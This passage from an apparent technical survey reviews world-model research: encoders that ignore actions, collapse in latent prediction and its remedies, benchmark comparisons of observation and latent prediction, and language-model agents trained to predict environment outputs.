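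Another approach is to infer the missing actions with latent-action models, which learn a code for whatever changed between two frames. *OnlyAct* (2026) learns these codes from unlabelled video, then uses a modest amount of labelled data to map real actions to codes. For discrete actions, the mapping starts from the average code of the clips that show each action. Misra and colleagues point out that their lower bound also applies here, because the code may describe the background if the background explains more of the change than the action does. They expect latent actions to work in simple cases such as 3D games, where the player's action usually explains most of what changes.

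### World models that ignore the action

Even a model that receives the action during training may learn to ignore it. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that predict video of a robot from its actions. A model trained on successful demonstrations often showed the robot succeeding whatever action was commanded.

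Their measure, explained action information, is how much better the model's forecast gets when it knows the action:

explained action information = (average log loss without the action) − (average log loss with it)

To forecast without the action, the model averages its forecasts over the actions the evaluation policy might take. Bateman and colleagues prove that the resulting information estimate is at most I(a; s′ | s), the information the action provides about the next state. This is the inverse information from earlier, calculated for the full state.

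The same quantity measures how strongly log loss discourages a model from ignoring the action. If a driver stops at 99% of red lights, the action has an entropy of only 0.08 bits given a red light, so a model that ignores the action has an excess loss of at most 0.08 bits at each one. If the driver stopped at random half the time, the excess could be a full bit.

Bateman and colleagues' theorem applies when the model and the environment are evaluated on the same states and actions, so it doesn't limit how well a model trained on expert data responds under a different policy. The theorem is therefore narrower than their description of the bound as a ceiling on any model trained on the data. In their experiment in Four Rooms, a small navigation task, a model trained on 150 expert episodes followed the expert's usual behaviour almost regardless of the command, while one trained on 300,000 responded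 correctly almost everywhere. The expert sometimes deviated from its usual action, and the larger dataset apparently contained enough of these deviations for the model to learn to respond to commands.

Across different amounts of data in Four Rooms, explained action information correlated at 0.979 with the accuracy of the model's simulations. Some correlation is expected because both improve with more data, but the measure was a good indicator of accuracy in this simple, deterministic task.

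Bateman and colleagues then collected data designed to increase action influence. Their algorithm, AIM, rewards a robot for transitions whose outcome makes the chosen action easier to identify, and for visiting states that are rare in the data. It also keeps the robot's policy close to earlier behaviour, so that the robot explores variations on the demonstrations first. In the simulated task Push-T, where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block, they added 500 AIM episodes, collected in five rounds of 100, to about 3,000 expert episodes. In 10-step predictions, the resulting model placed the arm as accurately as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as much data.

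They also tested 33-step predictions. The scores below are the fraction of relevant pixels that the model got right. The combined score for each step is the lower of the arm and block scores. The imitation policy is a weak copy of the expert, and the push-away policy deliberately moves the block away from its goal.

| Training data | Arm, imitation policy | Arm and block, imitation policy | Arm and block, push-away policy |
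|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.344 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 recovery episodes | 0.315 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 3,000 recovery + 500 AIM | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.223 |

The recovery episodes alternate between random movement and expert play. AIM helped greatly when the model had to predict behaviour close to the demonstrations. It helped little for the push-away policy, which is far from them, and there the recovery episodes alone were better than the expert episodes with AIM. On the imitation policy, collecting all 500 episodes with the first version of the learned reward worked slightly better than updating the reward between rounds, so some of the algorithm's complexity may be unnecessary. The researchers trained only one model per dataset. They measured the accuracy of the predicted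 video but did not test whether an agent trained in the model earns more reward.

Another approach to the problem is to change the training loss. *CAER* (2026) compares a model's predictions with and without the action in each small part of a video, and uses the difference to weight the loss. This score needs no second model, but it measures only how much the prediction depends on the action, so a model that responds strongly but wrongly also gets a high score. Bateman and colleagues' measure instead compares the predictions with what happens.

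Maximising action influence doesn't guarantee that the data cover every action. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) studies representations based on empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what follows. It gives an example of two states that differ only in the effect of one action. The policy that the objective selects never takes that action, so the two states get the same representation, as the two junctions do under Still's objective.

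## Benchmark comparisons of observation and latent prediction

An encoder that learns by predicting the next camera image has to learn to predict details such as the wallpaper. With latent prediction, the model only has to predict z′, the encoding of the next image, so the encoder can leave the wallpaper out, and z can still express Q* if it also predicts the reward. Latent prediction therefore seems to avoid Huszár's objection that likelihood gives every observed bit the same weight. However, an encoder that maps every input to the same constant makes z′ perfectly predictable. Every system that uses latent prediction needs some protection against this collapse, and the choice of protection affects what z contains.

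### How an encoder collapses

The usual latent loss is the squared distance between a forecast g(z, a) and a target, the encoder's output for the next observation:

latent loss = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖²

If training can change both the prediction and the target, it can lower the loss by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict. For example, if the encoder divides all its outputs by 10 and the predictor adjusts, the squared error falls by a factor of 100, although z contains as much information as before. Partial collapse is more common than collapse to a constant output. In partial collapse, z might still have 50 entries, but they vary along only a few independent directions.

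Randomness in the environment adds to the pressure. Suppose the next z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best forecast is 0, with an average squared error of 1, but the encoder can remove that error by mapping both outcomes to 0. This is useful if the outcome is noise, but not if it is the coin toss that the agent has to name. Ni and colleagues prove that the loss used in practice is at least as large as an ideal loss that compares the forecast with the average next z. The gap is the variance of the next z, so it disappears in deterministic environments.

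### Stop-gradients and slowly updated targets

The most common protection is the stop-gradient, which treats the target as a fixed number during each update. The target can come from the current encoder or from a copy that slowly follows it as a moving average. In the example with +1 and −1, the stop-gradient prevents an update from lowering the loss by merging the two outcomes in the target. Ni and colleagues prove that stop-gradient training can settle at an encoder whose forecasts equal the average next z. Without the stop-gradient, training may move away from such an encoder.

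Matching the average is a weaker condition than the definition of an information state requires. Suppose the next z is always 0 after one clue, and +1 or −1 with equal probability after another. The average is 0 in both cases, so training with squared error doesn't push the encoder to distinguish the clues, even if a later reward depends on whether z is 0. Losses that compare whole distributions avoid this problem in principle.

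Ni and colleagues also prove that the stop-gradient prevents collapse in a simplified model, extending a theorem by Tang and co-authors. In this model, the encoder is a matrix φ that multiplies the last few steps of the history, the predictor is linear and always the best one for the current encoder, there is no reward loss, and updates are infinitely small. Under these assumptions, φᵀφ never changes during training. This matrix determines the lengths of the encoder's columns and the angles between them, so columns that start out linearly independent stay that way.

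The proof depends on the best linear predictor's errors being uncorrelated with z. If they were correlated, the predictor could use the correlation to improve. The update to φ is proportional to the correlation between the history and the errors. Multiplying this update by φᵀ turns the history into z, so the product is zero and φᵀφ stays constant. Without the stop-gradient, the update has an extra term from the target that nothing cancels.

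The constant encoder is still a perfect solution, but under this theorem, training that starts from a good encoder doesn't reach it. The theorem guarantees that training preserves the number of independent directions in z, but not that those directions contain anything useful. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for nonlinear networks or when the agent also learns from reward.

### Reward losses and regularisers

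Another protection is to train the encoder on reward or value at the same time. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for comparing such systems, includes TD-MPC2, which combines a stop-gradient latent loss with losses for predicting reward and value. The reward and value losses rule out the constant encoder, but they offer little protection when rewards are rare, and they protect only the distinctions that affect reward.

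Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict representations of missing or future data without reconstructing the data. Many of them learn without reward, so they need something other than reward to prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a JEPA from camera images and actions by adding a regulariser called SIGReg to the latent loss. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), it was the first JEPA world model to train stably from pixels with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse.

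SIGReg pushes the values of z towards a standard normal distribution in every direction. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) describes how it projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and compares the projected values in each direction with a normal distribution. The comparison uses characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by its averages over waves of different frequencies. At frequency 2, the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution is 0.14, while that of a constant has magnitude 1, so a collapsed encoder receives a large penalty.

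However, *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) points out that SIGReg doesn't indicate which variation is worth keeping, and adds depth information during training on outdoor robot data to steer z towards physical structure. The three-bit example from the information-bottleneck section shows the problem. Suppose z is a single number, and a simpler regulariser requires it to have mean 0 and variance 1. Bit B never changes, so an encoder that keeps B has a latent loss of 0. Bit A flips 10% of the time, so an encoder that keeps A has a correlation of 0.8 between steps and a loss of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The encoder therefore keeps B, although the reward depends on A. When capacity is scarce, latent prediction favours reliable facts, as observation prediction does.

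*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, every encoder with the lowest latent loss recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. The state must be normally distributed and follow linear dynamics that meet a further condition. z must have as many entries as the state, and those entries must be uncorrelated with variance 1. Actions must also be independent of the state, which rules out data from a trained agent.

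*AnyGoal* (2026) includes a JEPA that avoids collapse by also learning to predict the action between two observations. A constant encoder fails at this, but the action loss doesn't penalize an encoder for ignoring things the agent doesn't control, like the traffic light in the earlier counterexample.

### The missing entropy term

Stop-gradients and regularisers may look like unrelated tricks. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, derive both from a single objective. If P is the model's distribution over pairs of representations, the encoder and the model together should maximise:

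average log P(z, z′) + H(z, z′)

The sum of the likelihood and entropy terms is the negative KL divergence between the distribution of pairs that the encoder produces and the model's distribution, so its maximum is 0. The likelihood term is higher when the model can predict the representations of related observations from each other (alignment). The entropy term is higher when representations spread out (uniformity).

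If the encoder halves one entry of z and the model adjusts, the same probability fits into half the space, so the density doubles and the log likelihood rises by 1 bit, although nothing has become more predictable. The entropy falls by 1 bit, so the sum of the two stays the same. Likelihood alone isn't enough because, without the entropy term, the encoder could raise it without limit by shrinking z. It can't do this with observations, because it can't rescale them.

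Different estimates of the entropy lead to familiar losses. An estimate based on distances between data points gives a contrastive loss. One that assumes a normal distribution gives a penalty on low variance and on correlation between entries, which is close to VICReg. Mikulasch and Zenke also show that predictive models with a stop-gradient approximately maximise the entropy of each z given the earlier ones.

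Some of these losses also contain a term that maximises the mutual information between z and z′. In tests on image datasets, Mikulasch and Zenke found no systematic benefit from this term. On CIFAR-100, removing it changed the accuracy of a linear classifier by at most 1.2 percentage points, while the choice of entropy estimator changed accuracy by about 4 points for one type of latent space. This agrees with Tschannen and colleagues' doubts about mutual information.

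The theory also gives reason to doubt that latent prediction discards irrelevant detail such as wallpaper. If the encoder is invertible on the data, maximising the latent objective is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the observations, and the entropy term pushes the encoder towards invertibility. Mikulasch and Zenke therefore suggest that these methods may discard very little. Image representations often have hundreds or thousands of entries, far more than the few tens of independent factors estimated for natural images. Latent prediction may instead help by arranging the information in a more convenient form. Any robustness to distractors would then come from limited capacity, approximate entropy estimates or the course of training, and a better-trained model might lose it.

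They also prove that such a model recovers the true hidden variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). The result requires that the true and modelled forecast errors be normally distributed with a fixed covariance, that the encoder be invertible on the data, and that the predictor cover the latent space. In a simulation with a moving dot and a distorted image, a linear function of z recovered the position with an R² of 0.94. A stop-gradient version recovered it only approximately.

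### What VJEPA has to assume

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, replaces the single forecast of a standard JEPA with a probability distribution over future representations, and argues that the result can be an information state for control. The objective comes from a lower bound on mutual information:

I(z; z′) ≥ average log p(z′ | z) + H(z′)

Huang drops the entropy term because it depends only on the target encoder, which changes slowly. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a method for learning from recorded data. But if the target encoder moves 1% of the way towards the trained encoder at each update, it covers 63% of the distance in 100 updates. Its entropy can therefore fall over a training run, and the dropped term would have penalised this.

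Huang also proves that a constant encoder can't have the lowest possible loss if the target encoder gives different outputs for at least two inputs. That condition assumes much of what needs proving, since the target encoder is a moving average of the trained one. The theorem also requires that the context helps to predict the target, which Huang doesn't state. If the agent sees an independent coin toss at every step, the targets differ, but no encoder of the past can improve the forecast, so a constant encoder has the lowest possible loss.

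For control, Huang requires z to determine, for every sequence of future actions, the probabilities of the total future cost. Huang says that training doesn't guarantee this property by itself, and lists conditions under which it would hold:

- A true information state exists, such as the belief state.
- The target encoder can represent it.
- The predictor can represent its exact transition probabilities.
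- Training comes close to the best possible solution over a wide enough range of prediction horizons.
- The cost is a function of z.

The last condition serves the same purpose as the reward condition in the definition of an information state. Without it, a constant z would qualify in every task.

Huang's requirement is also too weak for an agent that can react to what it sees. Suppose an agent gets clue X or clue Y and can then leave with a sure reward of 0.7 or walk on to two doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. After X, a sign at the doors will show which one is right, and after Y the sign will be blank. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance earns the same after both clues: 0.7 for leaving, or a half chance of 1 for walking on and opening a particular door. An encoder that merges the clues therefore meets the requirement, even if it encodes the sign later. But the agent should walk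 on after X and leave after Y. If the clues are equally likely, it averages 0.85 when it can tell them apart and at most 0.75 when it can't.

An encoder avoids this failure if z meets the stricter condition of predicting its own future values and the cost depends only on z. The later z must specify a door after X but not after Y, so an encoder that merges the clues can't predict its next value correctly. Huang's derivation starts from this stricter condition, so its conclusion holds for encoders that meet it.

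Huang also shows that forecasting only the average z′ is enough for planning if the cost is quadratic in z′ and the forecast errors are normally distributed with a spread that doesn't depend on the action. Uncertainty then adds the same amount to the cost of every action, so it doesn't change which one is best. The abstract reports a test in a noisy toy environment, where VJEPA filtered out distractors that made reconstruction-based models fail.

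### One algorithm, three encoders

In 2024, Ni and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of observation and latent prediction. They kept the reinforcement-learning algorithm fixed and changed only one auxiliary loss, so differences in return came from the encoder's training. The encoder learned from reward alone, from reward and latent prediction, or from reward and observation prediction.

The first benchmark was MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots such as a cheetah and an ant learn to move. The observations are lists of 17 to 376 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. After 500,000 steps, with 12 runs per task, latent prediction did much better on every task than training on reward alone, except on Humanoid, which has the largest observation. On most tasks it matched or beat ALM(3), a more complicated agent that also plans with its model, and it ran 50% faster.

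Removing the stop-gradient, so that training could change the target, lowered returns in every MuJoCo task. The researchers measured collapse by the rank of a batch of representations, the number of independent directions in which they vary. The rank started at 50, the maximum, and fell sharply without the stop-gradient, especially in tasks with large observations. These agents were also learning from reward, so the reward loss alone didn't prevent partial collapse.

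Next, the researchers added between 16 and 256 random noise values to each observation and trained the agents for 1.5 million steps. Observation prediction degraded much faster than latent prediction as the noise grew. This doesn't follow from the exact proofs, since z doesn't have to store independent noise. But if a robot has 17 real measurements and 256 noise values, 94% of its observation is noise. Most of the prediction error then comes from unpredictable values, which probably makes the encoder's updates much less reliable.

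The encoder with no prediction loss did worst, which surprised the researchers, since it never had to predict the noise. The reward doesn't encourage storing noise either, but an encoder that learns from reward alone gets a weak signal about which of its hundreds of inputs matter. Predicting observations helps the encoder find the real measurements, because only those can be predicted. Every method failed on the ant task with 128 noise dimensions.

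The robustness in MuJoCo may not carry over to distractors with structure, such as the moving backgrounds on which Li's latent-prediction agent did poorly.

The third benchmark was a set of 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves through a small grid world, sees only part of it, and gets a reward only on success. The agents used a recurrent network to summarise the history. Observation prediction did best, followed by latent prediction and then reward alone. The observations are clean, deterministic and only 147 numbers long, so there was little irrelevant detail to waste capacity on. The next observation also gives the encoder a fixed target from the start, whereas the quality of a latent target depends on the encoder that produces it. This difference matters most when the reward is too rare to improve the encoder.

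Ni and colleagues also compared this joint training with a two-phase version, in which the encoder was trained to predict the reward and the next observation or latent, but not by Q-learning. Joint training did as well or better, with the largest gain for latent prediction. This fits their theorem that an encoder that can express Q* and predict its own next latent doesn't need a separate reward model.

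The rank measurements in MiniGrid only partly matched the theory. The representation kept its rank with a moving-average target but lost it with a stop-gradient copy of the current encoder, although the theorem covers both targets. The recurrent agent that learned from reward alone also lost rank. The researchers recommend latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards. They call this guidance preliminary, and they didn't test images.

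### Combining both kinds of prediction

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, tested both observation and latent prediction on images. Their agent, OG-SPR, turns three stacked camera frames into a state representation and combines it with the action. From these, one network predicts the next image, and another repeatedly predicts the state representation up to five steps ahead, with targets from a periodically updated copy of the encoder. The agent also predicts its rewards over the next few steps. Small linear adapters between the shared representation and the latent loss keep the loss from constraining the representation directly.

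They trained it for 500,000 steps on 28 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per task. The table gives average scores out of 1,000. It also gives the average ratio to the score of DrQ-v2, an agent without a prediction loss, with the random-play score subtracted from both.

| Agent | Average score | Average ratio to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 510 | 1.00 |
| MR.Q (latent prediction) | 599 | 2.84 |
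| Unnamed agent (observation prediction) | 607 | 2.65 |
| OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 |
| OG-SPR without observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| OG-SPR without latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| OG-SPR without adapters | 597 | 3.73 |

The raw scores of the two single-prediction versions of OG-SPR differ by only 7 points out of 1,000. The large differences in the last column come from hard tasks on which DrQ-v2 scores almost nothing. On dog-run, for example, OG-SPR scored 90 and DrQ-v2 scored 10, so the ratio is large although both robots ran badly. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps on the humanoid tasks, the gain was clearer. OG-SPR scored 339 on standing and 316 on walking, against 79 and 54 for the best competitor.

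Some of the evidence for combining observation and latent prediction is weaker. On a more robust average, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, the version without observation prediction had a ratio of 1.63 and the full agent 1.61. The researchers also chose the weight of the latent loss on two of the 28 tasks, one of which was dog-run. On Atari games with 100,000 training steps, the full agent averaged 0.81 of the human score, below MR.Q at 0.90 and the unnamed agent at 0.93.

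To see what each loss contributed, the researchers froze the encoders and trained linear models to estimate the robot's joint positions and speeds. Latent prediction made the current values easier to recover from the state representation, while observation prediction gave better forecasts of the next values from the state and action combined. The full agent was close to the latent version at recovering current values and often between the two versions at forecasting the next ones.

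### LeWorldModel and its successors

LeWM, a latent-prediction model by Maes and colleagues, learns from recordings without reward and has no policy network. To reach a goal image, the agent simulates many action sequences with the model and picks the one that ends closest to the goal's representation. Maes and colleagues also tested whether the model's prediction error rose when something unexpected happened, such as an object teleporting or changing colour.

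*JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds physical information to LeWM's training and uses a retrained LeWM as the baseline. During training, JEPA-x receives images and, from the simulator, the positions and shapes of the objects. A single predictor has to predict both the next image representation and the next physical representation from either kind of input. After training, the agent uses only images. The paper also tests a simpler variant of LeWM that learns to output the physical state directly from z. The table shows success rates over three training runs on LeWM's four tasks.

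| Task | LeWM | LeWM + state output | JEPA-x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 74.7% | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| OGBench-Block (moving a cube) | 64.9% | 70.2% | 78.7% |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 94.9% | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 82.7% | 82.6% | 83.6% |

They then trained one model on 22 combinations of objects and tasks, including stacking, insertion and tossing. LeWM succeeded 53.6% of the time and JEPA-x 78.2%. Training z to output the physical state made the object's position easier to read, raising R² from 0.978 to 0.991, but success barely changed, at 53.7%. Information can therefore be easy to read from z without helping the planner, and Kim warned against assuming otherwise when interpreting probes.

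Another of their tests addresses sufficiency more directly. They froze each encoder and trained a new predictor on it. This can expose a problem with training an encoder and predictor together, which is that they can settle on a z that only that predictor handles well. The new predictor's error over several steps, relative to a forecast of no change, was 0.361 for LeWM and 0.104 for JEPA-x. When they paired each video with the wrong physical recording, success dropped to 3.6%, so the gain depended on correct physical information and not just on the extra loss.

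*LeWAM* (2026) extends the approach by learning to predict actions together with latent states. Across four tasks, an agent that chose actions directly succeeded 86.7% of the time with an encoder trained for the task, compared with 79.0% or 75.8% with DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image encoder, depending on which of its features the agent used. A frozen encoder can't collapse, but DINOv2's features were less useful for control on these tasks. SIGReg also made the positions of objects easier to read from z.

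Kaplowitz and colleagues applied latent prediction to teams of agents in the game StarCraft, using both SIGReg and a moving-average target. Their agents matched or exceeded the best competing world-model method on four of eight maps and beat the best method without a world model on seven.

### Where the benchmarks meet the proofs

Some of the results fit the theory closely. Representations lost rank when training could change the target, and Ni and colleagues' different latent losses did about equally well in the nearly deterministic MuJoCo tasks, as their analysis predicts. The difference in returns between the encoders is harder to relate to the proofs. In standard MuJoCo the observation is treated as the full state, so an encoder that copied it would meet every condition in the chain. All three encoders could in principle express Q*, and the comparison measured how quickly the agents learned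 to use their representations.

MiniGrid is a better test because the agent has to remember things it no longer sees. Even there, the proofs show only that both kinds of prediction can be sufficient when combined with reward prediction or an exact Q*. They don't show which kind will reach sufficiency sooner in training. The returns don't show whether z was sufficient either, because reward also shaped the encoders of the best agents. None of these studies measured the excess log loss or the information about the next observation that z had dropped. Measuring either requires knowing the best possible predictor, which is feasible in a small grid world.

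LeWM's planner also assumes that situations with nearby representations are close to each other for the purposes of the task, which none of the sufficiency proofs covers. A sufficient z remains sufficient under any reversible transformation, even one that completely changes the distances between its values. On Push-T, JEPA-x's encoder reduced the error of a newly trained predictor by about a third compared with LeWM, but the planner succeeded no more often.

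## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so if their training text includes what an environment returned after each action, they are trained to predict observations with log loss. Agents built on these models read many such observations, including error messages, search results and web pages, which makes them a natural place to test the claim. But they also keep most of their history in context while they act, so it is unclear what to count as z, and good predictions are weak evidence that a compact z would be enough.

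### Forecasts that bypass z

Suppose a language model writes a summary of its history and then predicts the next observation without seeing the history. A good forecast then shows that the summary contains what the forecast needed. *Textual Belief States for World Models* calls this design strict. In a leaky design, the predictor also sees the history, so its forecasts can be perfect even if the summary is the same every time.

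The paper's strict model works in three stages. It first writes z, a list of facts, from the history. It then writes the next z from the current z and the action, and finally the next observation from the next z and the action. The same network performs all three stages, but only the first takes the history as input.

The paper argues that z must be predictively sufficient if a strict model forecasts perfectly. This follows from the excess-log-loss identity for an encoder that always gives the same summary for the same history. But the paper also states the result for encoders that write summaries at random, and for those it is false. In the earlier example, the next door is green with probability 0.7 after one history and 0.4 after another. The encoder could write "green" 70% of the time after the first and 40% after the second, and the predictor could repeat the word. Averaged over the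 encoder's random choices, the forecasts are exactly right, but an agent that reads "green" can't tell which history it had, so it doesn't know whether to buy the ticket for 0.55. Measuring log loss separately for each summary reveals the flaw, because the predictor is then certain and often wrong. The flaw doesn't affect the paper's test results, because the model always wrote its most likely summary in those tests.

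Because the summary z is text, the researchers couldn't train by ordinary gradient descent through it. They adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Their version samples several summaries per history, several next summaries from each, and several observations from each of those. Each summary's score is the average score of the forecasts that descend from it.

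The tests used TextWorld and ScienceWorld, two sets of text games whose simulators reveal the true state to researchers. The forecast score measures how well the predicted facts match the next observation, and the state score how well the facts in z match those needed to produce it. Both are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise missing and false facts. These are the results on the most complicated observations:

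| Game and model size | Forecast, leaky | Forecast, strict | State, leaky | State, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 4 billion parameters | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

In TextWorld the two designs forecast about equally well, but the strict model's state score was 21% higher at the smaller size and 25% higher at the larger. The argument predicts this pattern. The paper's headline gain of 57% comes from the smaller model in ScienceWorld, where the strict model's forecasts were also twice as good. That result favours strict training, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast well with a poor z.

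Models with similar one-step accuracy can also differ in accuracy at later steps. When rewarded only for forecast accuracy, the smaller model scored 0.733 one step ahead in TextWorld and 0.408 nine steps ahead. Adding rewards for a well-formed, compact z that agreed with the predicted observation barely changed the one-step score (0.729) but raised the nine-step score to 0.570. The researchers didn't test whether an agent that reads z acts better.

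### Next-latent prediction in transformers

In an ordinary transformer, attention can retrieve information from any earlier token, so the last layer's vector at each position needs to contain only what is required to predict the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) treats this vector as z. It trains the transformer on next-token prediction as usual and adds a small network that predicts the next z from only the current z and the next token. A stop-gradient on the target helps prevent collapse. A further loss trains the predicted z to give the same next-token probabilities as the real one.

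They prove that if both predictions are exact, z determines the probabilities of the whole future text. The proof combines the earlier argument for next-step forecasts with a recursive update. The theorem covers only text, not rewards or the choice of actions.

One experiment used 91 million random routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. Under every training objective, the model's top prediction was always a legal turn. When the researchers forced random detours, the ordinary transformer produced a valid route 85% of the time and the next-latent version 95%. Given two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, the ordinary model continued both identically in 65% of cases and the next-latent model in 71%. A legal top choice is a much weaker requirement than zero excess log loss, so these differences don't show that equally good predictors can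 have different representations. A third model, trained to predict eight tokens at once, also produced valid routes 95% of the time on the detours, so part of the gain may come from looking further ahead rather than from predicting z.

In Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the next-latent version solved 54.8% of problems when trained to look one step ahead. Models with ordinary training solved 33.1%, and those trained with multi-token prediction at the same horizon solved 39.2%. With a horizon of eight steps, the next-latent version's lead over multi-token prediction shrank to 1.4 percentage points (58.7% against 57.3%).

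The benefits were smaller for ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The next-latent versions averaged 58.8% and 59.2% on standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary model, and their next-token loss was about 0.04 bits per token worse. But z did carry information about later tokens. The small network could draft text by updating z repeatedly, and the full model accepted an average of 2.7 to 4.9 drafted tokens in a row, although the training objective covered only one or two steps ahead. This is a strict test because the small network's only information about earlier tokens came from z.

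### What the current screen leaves out

Models that predict the next screen of a phone app usually see only the current screen and the action. The current screen may not show, for instance, that an agent moved a file a few steps earlier. *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures what this input omits, using StateAliasBench, a benchmark of 800 pairs of histories recorded in real Android apps. The two histories in a pair end on the same screen and continue with the same action, but the results differ because of something hidden: the location of a file, the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or the deadline of a timer.

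A model that sees only the screen and the action has to make the same forecast for both histories. If they are equally common and each result is certain, the excess log loss is at least 1 bit. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if both forecasts are right, so these models score exactly zero by design. The more informative results come from giving the models extra input. The researchers took three existing models, left their weights unchanged, and measured the percentage of pairs they got right:

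| Input besides the screen and the action | Code2World | gWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full history | 15.6 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| State inferred from an agent's notes (Mobile-Agent-v2) | 35.4 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| State inferred by a network trained for it | 77.4 | 76.1 | 59.6 |
| The true hidden state | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

Liu and colleagues use the excess-log-loss identity to interpret such scores. A model with the full history has all the information the past could provide, so the errors in that row must come from how it uses its input. These models learned from single screens, so a long history is unfamiliar input. They did much better with a short statement of the relevant facts than with the full history, although the statement can't contain more information.

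In another test, the researchers swapped which of two objects an operation had succeeded on and which it had failed on. Even when the agent's notes recorded both results, the model that read them sometimes got an object's current state wrong.

The network was trained on labels of the true hidden state, so the experiment shows that a model can recover this state from the history, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting screens. The effect on whole tasks was also small. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.4 solved 56.0% alone, 58.6% with a model that predicted the results of its actions, and 60.6% when that model also received the inferred state. The inferred state thus helped the agent solve only about two more tasks. Either the hidden state seldom determines success on these tasks, or the agent's other weaknesses matter more.

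### Training on the environment's raw output

Reinforcement learning for language-model agents normally updates the model only on the tokens it wrote. The environment's outputs are included in the context but not in the loss. In the 50,000 terminal sessions used as training data in *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), these outputs make up about 45% of the tokens. The paper's method includes them in the loss during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts.

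Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, include them during reinforcement learning. Their agents solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal and get a reward only if the final tests pass. With an 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, so GRPO had little to learn from. Yet a failed attempt still shows how the terminal responds to commands. ECHO adds the log loss on the terminal's output, multiplied by 0.05, to the usual GRPO loss. It needs no extra attempts. The table gives success rates on 100 held-out training-style tasks and on the harder public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0:

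| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on expert sessions | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The doubling on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is based on small numbers. Each model made 445 attempts, and successes rose from 12 to 23 for the 8B model and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model. The fine-tuned model gained only one success. On the held-out tasks, the plain 8B model trained with ECHO matched the one that was fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert sessions and then trained with GRPO. Part of what a model learns from expert sessions may therefore be how a terminal behaves, which it can also learn from its own attempts.

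Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to predict by measuring their log loss on sessions recorded by a different, stronger model. For the 8B model, ECHO cut the loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar ones. GRPO alone barely changed the loss, even though it raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 34% to 55%, so an agent can get much better at acting with almost no improvement in prediction.

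The weight on the prediction loss mattered a lot. At 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could end in useless sessions whose output was easy to predict. This is a behavioural version of collapse, in which the agent chooses dull actions that make its observations easier to predict.

The researchers also trained their best 8B agent for another 100 steps on the prediction loss alone, without the reward. Its success rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on familiar tasks, by 10.0 on writing Python scripts and by 5.2 on a set of system tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a harder set. On all but the familiar tasks, they had to discard attempts with malformed commands, because the loss otherwise taught the agent to predict its own failures. These figures are the best results during the extra training, so they overstate the benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the output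 in the harder set is less informative about what to do next. That would fit the theory, since log loss rewards predicting any output, whether or not it bears on a decision.

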